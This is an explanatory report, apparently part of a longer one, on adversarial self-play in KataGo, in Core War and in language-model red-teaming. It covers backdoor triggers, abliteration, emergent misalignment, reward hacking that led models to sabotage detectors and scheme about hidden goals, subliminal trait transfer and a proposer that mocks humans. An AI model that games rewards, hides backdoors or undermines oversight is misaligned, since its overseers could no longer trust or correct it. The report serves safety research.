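In Go, players take turns placing stones, capture groups by surrounding them and try to control the most territory. KataGo, a free program created by David Wu, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. A search then plays out those moves and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, which produces better choices than the network alone. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that KataGo plays many games using the search, the network learns to predict the search's choices, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

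KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Without search, the strongest network of 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player. With 4,096 visits, it was much stronger than the best human players.

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained adversaries to beat it. Each adversary learned only from its own moves, used KataGo's network to predict the replies, and trained against early versions of KataGo before moving on to the latest one. Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this attack completely.

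The researchers then trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of its games against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits, and still won 72% against KataGo with 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

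The second adversary plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. In 2020, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that cycles like this become rarer in games like Go as players get stronger, which would make self-play safer at high levels. The adversary is a clear counterexample. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy by studying its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

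Wu thinks KataGo's network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. For example, a group with two "eyes" (empty points it encloses) is usually safe, and the stones at the corners of an eye usually show whether the eye is real. This rule fails when a group loops back on itself. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network had little chance to learn the exception.

### Three defences

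In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to fix the problem. The first was already part of KataGo's training. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, initially 0.08%, had started from positions containing rings. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type caused the problem.

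The table shows how often adversaries won when researchers trained them against each finished program. It includes Wang and colleagues' earlier results for comparison.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice with rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
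| Practice with rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence that trained on attacks worked well against those attacks. The original ring adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023, and the program from the ninth round could beat all the earlier adversaries. But new adversaries kept finding variations on the ring that a human player would see as almost the same problem. One adversary found a different weakness. It got the December 2023 KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rules prevented it from recapturing, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

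The defences did make attacks harder. The separate adversary in the table needed less than 5% of the defended program's training compute to win 81% of games when the program had 512 visits, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the program had 4,096. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, which limited how many different attacks the program could practise against.

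The vision transformer also lost, so KataGo's type of network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, because a player whose only opponent is equally strong and judges positions the same way has little reason to explore unusual ones.

KataGo has continued to train since these experiments. In an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he considers the underlying problem unsolved, since each combination of ring size, eyes and neighbouring groups can be a new exception. He gave no win rates against new adversaries, so it is unclear how hard it would be to attack the current KataGo.

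### Programs that improved against strangers

A more encouraging result comes from Core War, a game in which two or more programs share a simulated computer's memory. Each is written to keep running while making the others crash, for example by overwriting their instructions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write and modify such programs. In each round, the system kept the versions that did best against the winners of all earlier rounds, and the best of these joined the opponents for the next round. The language model's weights never changed.

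The researchers then matched the evolved programs against 317 programs written by people. They measured a program's generality as the share of these that it beat or tied with. Across 96 runs, average generality rose over the rounds. When the researchers instead evolved programs against a single human-written opponent, the programs beat or tied with an average of 28% of a similar collection. One of the best programs from the multi-round runs beat or tied with 85%, but the researchers picked it as an example, so it isn't typical.

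This result doesn't contradict the Go results, because the two experiments tested different things. People wrote the 317 programs without knowing what the evolved ones would do. KataGo would pass a test like that, since it beats professionals who never took part in its training. Kumar and colleagues didn't freeze their final programs and evolve new opponents to exploit them, which is the test that KataGo failed. Their result is good evidence that training against changing opponents helps against unfamiliar ones, but it gives little evidence about how well the programs would do against opponents developed to exploit them.

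### A larger pool, or a different game?

Generality also rose when Kumar and colleagues had each new program face only the most recent winners, or just the last one, instead of the full, growing pool of past opponents. The full pool's clearest benefit was to reduce the number of cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by 77% compared with facing only the last winner. However, every version started each round's search from all the earlier winners, so even a program that faced one opponent could inherit skills from much older winners. This inheritance may have provided some of the same benefit as the full pool.

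The version of KataGo that went through nine rounds also had a pool of opponents, because its training data still included games against all the earlier adversaries. This probably explains why it could still beat them, but it didn't prepare the program for a new adversary. All the earlier adversaries used some form of the ring attack, so the pool was less varied than you might expect from its size.

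Training against a pool of saved past versions can even slow learning slightly. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), an agent that always played the card game against its current self had win rates 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points higher than one that played past versions. The paper's explanation is that the current self is always at the right level, whereas older versions no longer expose the mistakes the agent still makes. The test measured wins, not exploitability, so the pool may still have made the agent harder to exploit.

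A pool of training opponents may work better if they don't all come from the same source. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker agent against a league of strong players, hand-written weak players and the agent's own past versions. The weak players make mistakes that the agent might never see if it played only copies of itself.

Whether strength carries over also depends on the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) tested a team of language-model agents in two Minecraft contests. In one, the best plan depended heavily on what the other team did, and practicing against itself made the team worse against unfamiliar opponents. In the other, the opponents' strategy had little effect, so the efficiency the team gained from this practice could help against any opponent.

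In Core War, a program's success depends heavily on its opponent, but some strategies work against most opponents. Programs that ran many copies of their instructions at once tended to do best, because an opponent had to stop every copy. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour. A pool of opponents can push programs towards a broadly effective strategy if the game has one. Good general play in Go also beats nearly everyone, but the board allows so many positions that a rare weakness can survive millions of games. None of these experiments changes the pool and the game separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

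### When training hides a fault

In Go, a weakness survived because the training partner rarely created the position that exposed it. A language model can have a similar weakness, called a backdoor, if someone deliberately trains it to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular phrase, or trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a harmless example. A model correctly answers that the capital of Peru is Lima, even if the user suggests Quito. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user. The backdoored model answers about 88% of ordinary test questions correctly, the same as before the backdoor was added, so testing won't reveal the fault unless someone guesses the phrase.

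In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove backdoors. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive several standard safety training methods, including adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely.

Suppose the model also agrees with wrong answers after similar phrases, such as "Quartz:" or "Ledger:". An attacker finds these phrases, and the model learns to answer correctly after them. It can do this by losing the habit of agreeing or by limiting the habit to the full trigger phrase. Both earn the same reward as long as the attacker never finds the full phrase. The attacker's success rate then falls to zero, and the fault appears to be gone.

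Finding the trigger seems to be the main difficulty. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identified the triggers in a less common type of language model, then trained the models to ignore them. The average attack success rate fell from 95% to 1%, with almost no loss of general quality. Researchers planted the hidden faults in all these experiments, so the results don't show how often ordinary training produces such faults.

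### Testing with new opponents

A defender's results against outside attacks are more informative than its results against its partner. Paulus and colleagues tried three established attack methods on the Qwen defenders from their comparison of AdvGame and Self-RedTeam. All three methods adapt to the model they are attacking. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts, while GCG searches for a short string of text to add to the request. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

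| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's robustness carried over well to readable attacks, the kind its own attacker writes. It did no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, and a quarter of the GCG attacks succeeded. Strength therefore carries over less to opponents that differ more from the training partner.

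In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

A convincing test would therefore freeze the defender first and only then train new attackers against it. The Go experiments suggest how to do this well:

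- Use several attackers with different starting points. The separate adversary won only 4% of games against the nine-round KataGo at 4,096 visits, which might have made the program look safe. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% at 65,536 visits.
- Let the attackers keep learning. The original ring adversary's record of 0 wins in 50 games is statistically compatible with a true win rate of up to about 6%. More games would have narrowed that range, but they would not have revealed that further training could raise the win rate to 47%.
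- Report how much compute the attackers used and how much the defender had for each move or answer. An attack that works only after a large training run is less worrying than a cheap one, and a failed attack is only evidence about attackers with a similar budget.

GPT-5.6's scores on held-out attacks don't meet this standard, because GPT-Red wrote both those attacks and the ones used in training. A stricter test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, preferably without starting from GPT-Red's weights.

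## What are the dangers of a partner with fewer restraints?

A model that refuses to write attacks can't help train another model to resist them, so developers often give the attacker fewer restraints than the model it trains. They can start from a helpful-only model, which never learns to refuse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of GPT-4o by filtering refusals out of the training data, then rewarding the model for answering every query. Developers can also use abliteration, which edits a finished model to remove the internal signal associated with refusing.

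Paulus and colleagues used an abliterated Llama-3.1-8B as the attacker in AdvGame, and the smaller experiments in *GPT-Red* used a helpful-only model. The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and rewarding it for successful attacks presumably reduced any tendency it had to refuse.

Abliteration changes more than refusals. The abliterated Llama gave harmful answers to 78.1% of HarmBench's plain requests, compared with 15.3% for the original. It also became less capable, and its score on ArenaHard, a test of difficult user requests, fell from 33.6 to 24.1. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) tested two families of models on decisions that gave them no reason to refuse. In both families, abliteration shifted how optimistic the models were and narrowed their vocabulary for uncertainty. One family expressed more confidence after abliteration and the other expressed less, so the side effects are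 hard to predict from one model to the next.

### A capable attacker could be stolen or misused

A finished attacker can be used against models other than its training partner. Paulus and colleagues tried AdvGame's attacker on the original Qwen and Llama models and compared it with PAIR, TAP and GCG, the public methods they also used to test their defenders. The table shows how often each succeeded on HarmBench:

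| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 49.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 42.8% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 34.4% |

The trained attacker performed about as well as methods anyone can download, so a criminal would gain little by stealing it. Building one is also inexpensive. Paulus and colleagues published their code, and each run used 16 GPUs for at most 48 hours. That is at most 768 GPU-hours, or a few thousand dollars at typical rental prices.

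GPT-Red would be more valuable to steal, since it broke nearly every model it faced and did much better than GPT-5.5 on hard tasks. A thief might need only its attacks. OpenAI's researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training run against other GPT-5 versions, and they often worked, especially on the older versions. A file of successful attacks is much smaller than a large model's weights and needs no special hardware to use.

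These experiments show what the attacker can do. The risk of theft is a reasonable inference, not a finding. If stolen, the attacker would probably mainly harm models that, unlike GPT-5.6, have not trained against GPT-Red's attacks. A small company's shopping agent is probably one of them.

OpenAI's main safeguard is to keep GPT-Red inside the company and separate from the models it deploys. According to its announcement, this makes the production models more robust without giving attackers access to GPT-Red's malicious skills. After GPT-Red broke into the vending machine agent, OpenAI also disclosed the weaknesses so that new protections could be tested.

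OpenAI wants its employees to use the attacker on many kinds of system, which makes it more useful but also increases the number of people and machines it could leak from. Keeping the attacker secret also can't stop outsiders from finding the same attacks, as one team did with the fake chain of thought.

The limits on what GPT-Red may edit keep its attacks realistic during training, but they would give less protection than they seem to if the model were stolen. Separate programs and models enforce the limits, so a thief could run GPT-Red without them.

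### Narrow training can have broad effects

An attacker earns rewards for deceiving other models, and a model that learns one kind of bad conduct sometimes learns others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called *emergent misalignment*, in 2025. They used 6,000 examples to train GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that had undisclosed security holes. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while none of the original GPT-4o's were. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

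In a control from the same study, the requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The broad misalignment did not appear, although the code was just as insecure. An attacker told that its injections are for a safety test may therefore be less likely to become broadly misaligned than one given no explanation.

The 20% figure also doesn't apply to other models. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that the rate depends on the training data and set-up, and that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways.

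Betley's model imitated bad answers, but attackers mostly learn from rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore tested reinforcement learning, rewarding o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for insecure code or for wrong advice about health, law or car repair. They then gave it 44 questions designed to draw out misaligned behaviour. Misalignment grew during training, and it grew substantially more in a helpful-only version of o3-mini than in the ordinary one. When the researchers instead trained GPT-4o models to imitate bad answers, the helpful-only version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. They suspect that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own attempts.

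This is the closest published match to how OpenAI trained the attackers in its smaller experiments. Those attackers also started from a helpful-only model and learned from rewards for harmful results. But the o3-mini models learned to mislead people who wanted help, whereas an attacker learns to trick another model during an exercise.

### What cheating on tests can lead to

Attackers also learn to exploit flaws in grading, as GPT-Red's predecessors did when they asked for answers in Chinese to trigger a rule about symbols. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied how such reward hacking affects a model. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those tricks could work. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse on tests unrelated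 to cheating. It tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time when asked to help build a detector for reward hacking. In half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding harmful ones.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, along with hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment, eight from an automated audit and two from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking trading rules. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, clearly above runs that never learned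 to cheat.

The results vary. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but not the broad misalignment that bad advice had caused.

Researchers also disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. Wang and colleagues found internal features in GPT-4o that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona". Strengthening that feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the comparison with a change of persona. They used the model's representations from before the harmful training to measure how far each test question was from the training data. Closer questions tended to draw out more "evilness", with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and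 evilness across 12 combinations of model and data. They also found no single direction of misalignment that worked across different models.

The two explanations predict different behaviour from an attacker. If training switches on a persona, the change could show up almost anywhere. If distance matters most, an attacker should be at its worst on requests that resemble attacks, such as drafting a persuasive email to a stranger, and close to normal on summarising a report. Wang and colleagues have the stronger causal evidence, because changing the feature changed the behaviour. But the correlation is large enough that it would be a mistake to test an attacker only on everyday questions.

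### Does training a model to attack change its wider behaviour?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly on an attacker from one of these games. Researchers measure how well the attacker attacks and how safe the defender becomes, but usually don't study the attacker further. AdvGame, for instance, reports general ability and safety scores for its defenders, but attack success for the trained attacker.

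A direct test would measure the attacker's honesty, its willingness to sabotage work and its behaviour towards ordinary users, before and after training. It would also train a second model for as long on harmless tasks, to separate the effect of learning to attack from the effect of additional reinforcement learning. The test should start from both an ordinary model and a helpful-only one, because removing refusals may do damage before attack training begins. Jose and Stastny mention work by Khursheed and colleagues on emergent misalignment caused by helpful-only training.

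Until someone runs such a test, the concern is based on analogy. The analogy is fairly good for a helpful-only attacker that learns from rewards, and weaker for one that has been given a clear explanation of why it is attacking.

### How well do the safeguards work?

Keeping the attacker's weights separate prevents any such change from passing directly into the finished defender. This is a stronger argument for separate weights than the mixed results on defenders' safety scores. But the attacker still runs inside the developer's systems. GPT-Red can write and run code in a terminal, so its honesty matters even if no customer ever uses it.

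OpenAI mixed ordinary training tasks into GPT-Red's run partly to preserve its honesty. Other experiments give some reason to think this helps. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples was enough to completely suppress misalignment in a model that had become misaligned from insecure code. However, OpenAI's published results for GPT-Red measure its attacks, not its honesty, so they don't show whether the added tasks worked.

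*Conditional misalignment* tested models after interventions that seem to remove emergent misalignment, including later training on harmless data. The models passed the usual tests but misbehaved again when prompts contained cues from the original training. An attacker gets such cues in every job, because each one starts with a goal to attack something. It could therefore look honest in ordinary conversation and still be dishonest with the engineers who use it for red-teaming.

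*Inoculation prompting* is a safeguard that takes fewer resources. The trainers tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to treat itself as a rule-breaker. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained with such a prompt still cheated, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never learned to cheat. An attacker's instructions could have the same effect by stating that the attack is an authorised test. The evidence is mixed, though. An earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, and *Conditional misalignment* found that cues from training can bring the misbehaviour back with this method too.

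Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. So asking an attacker whether it understands that its work is legitimate is a poor way to check how training has changed it.

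### Traits can pass through innocent-looking data

Separate weights don't protect an AI system from its partner's traits if those traits can pass through the data the partner produces. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can happen, and called it *subliminal learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered the lists and trained a "student" to imitate them. In one experiment, the student named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and 60% afterwards, although the lists contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that abilities and backdoors can pass to a student in the same way.

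The effect depended on the two models starting from the same weights. A toy model with two weights shows why. Its output on a number task is the sum of the weights, and its preference for owls is the second weight alone. The teacher started at (1, 1) and training moved it to (1, 2), so it outputs 3. A student that also starts at (1, 1) outputs 2. Gradient steps to match the teacher's output raise both weights equally, to (1.5, 1.5), so the student's preference for owls rises from 1 to 1.5. Another student starts at (3, 1) and outputs 4. The same training lowers its weights to (2.5, 0.5), so its preference for owls falls. Both students learned to match the teacher on the number task, but only the one that started from the teacher's original weights moved closer to the teacher's preference for owls.

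Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared base isn't strictly necessary, though transfer is much weaker without one. They trained small models, mostly with 160 million weights, on number lists from teachers that preferred a certain animal. They counted how many students ended up more likely to name that animal than every student in a control group:

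| Student's starting model, compared with the teacher's | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

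Filtering the data is not a reliable defence. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. A reviewer would have found no hidden messages in these random lists, but they still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in the Pythia models, though only 5% to 36% in the OLMo models.

The danger to a primary model therefore depends on what it learns from its partner:

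| Pairing | What the primary model learns from | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Defender that reads attacks | Rewards for its own answers | Low, with no direct route shown |
| Solver that attempts the partner's tasks | Rewards for its own answers | Low, except through the choice of tasks |
| Student that copies the partner's answers | The partner's text | High with a shared base |
| Student that matches the partner's word probabilities | The partner's prediction for each next word | High with a shared base |
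| One network in both roles | Updates for both roles | Direct, because the weights are the same |

The ratings in the last column are inferences, since the experiments used teachers and students rather than these adversarial pairs. In the second-to-last row, the student writes all the text itself and the partner only supplies probabilities. Tang and colleagues found that this set-up also transfers preferences, and more consistently than number lists did.

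GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 belong in the first row because GPT-5.6 isn't learning to write like GPT-Red. The risk would be higher if OpenAI also had GPT-Red write example answers for GPT-5.6 to copy, especially if the two models shared a base model.

A partner may also pass on its preferences in a less obvious way, by choosing between answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a biased teacher only selects from existing pairs of answers. Tang and colleagues note that preferences passed between different model families this way. AdvGame's defender also learns from a judge's choices between answers, and in the Llama experiments that judge was an abliterated model with 70 billion weights. Nobody has shown that the judge passed anything on, and the defender became safer on most tests. But anyone who worries about an unrestrained attacker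 has reason to check the judge too.

The obvious safeguard is to start the partner from a different base model. Tang's results suggest that this removes most of the effect when the data consists of numbers. But ordinary text can transmit more than numbers can, and other researchers have transferred preferences between model families through filtered prose.

### A partner that chooses the tasks may choose bad ones

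A proposer decides what the solver practises, so it has influence even if no trait passes through the data. Zhao and colleagues reported a worrying sign of this in Absolute Zero, where one model sets programming puzzles and solves them. At step 132 of the run with Llama-3.1-8B, the model wrote that the puzzle it was planning should be "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted", and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment" and mentioned several such cases from the Llama run, of which they show this one. They concluded that the method still needs oversight.

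The passage sounds worse out of context. The proposer was instructed to write a program whose output would be hard to predict, and was told that a "test subject" would attempt it as an IQ test. A model following those instructions will naturally try to outsmart someone. The proposer added the contempt for "less intelligent humans" itself, but its stated plan was to write a confusing Python function, as instructed.

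One example also can't show that self-play caused the remark. A model that writes something alarming once in 10,000 attempts will do so about five times in 50,000, and researchers will notice those five. To attribute the remark to self-play, we would need to know how often Llama wrote such things under the same instructions before self-play, and whether the rate rose during training. Zhao and colleagues report neither, and they don't claim to have found a harmful puzzle.

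A more serious version of this danger can arise without hostile thoughts. Absolute Zero's proposer gets a higher reward for tasks that the solver usually fails, and a refusal counts as a failure. If the solver refused a request for malware nine times in ten and complied once, the proposer would get a reward of 0.9 for that task, and the solver would be rewarded only for complying. Training would then teach the proposer to ask for malware and the solver to write it. This is an inference from the reward formula, and no one has reported seeing it happen. It is also unlikely in Absolute Zero, where each task is a small function and the rules forbid network access and certain packages. It is more plausible in systems that let the proposer set open-ended tasks.

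The data gates that keep self-play from collapsing only check whether a task is usable, so harmful tasks can pass them. A program that encrypts a victim's files, for example, can run without errors and give the same output twice. A separate check on content would catch the obvious cases, but it would also give the proposer an incentive to find harmful tasks that the check misses, so people would still need to read a sample of the tasks.

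### Which rules cover a model that is never released?

Most AI rules apply when a developer offers a model to others, but California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also covers some internal models. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those internal risks.

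An attacker could still fall outside much of the law:

- **The model may be too small.** Llama-3.1-8B took roughly 7 × 10²³ operations to train, less than a hundredth of the threshold. GPT-Red inherits the operations used for GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's paper compares its compute only with other OpenAI runs, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-Red counts.
- **The harm may be too small.** A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Thousands of separate thefts from people's shopping agents might never meet that definition.
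- **A theft may not be reportable.** The law treats stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.
- **There may be no public report on the model.** Developers must publish a transparency report when they make a new frontier model available to others, and an internal attacker never reaches that point.

The European Union's AI Act is less clear. Its duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the market. Its recitals exempt purely internal uses that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. OpenAI could argue that GPT-Red is only a tool for research and testing. A regulator could reply that GPT-Red is essential to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI sells.

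Company frameworks fill some of the gap. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers important agents that the company uses only internally. A model that reaches the framework's "High" capability level needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Prompt injection is not a separate category, so GPT-Red would have to reach one of these levels through its wider hacking ability. Google DeepMind extended its Frontier Safety Framework to some large internal deployments in September 2025, but only for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them, though SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow theirs.
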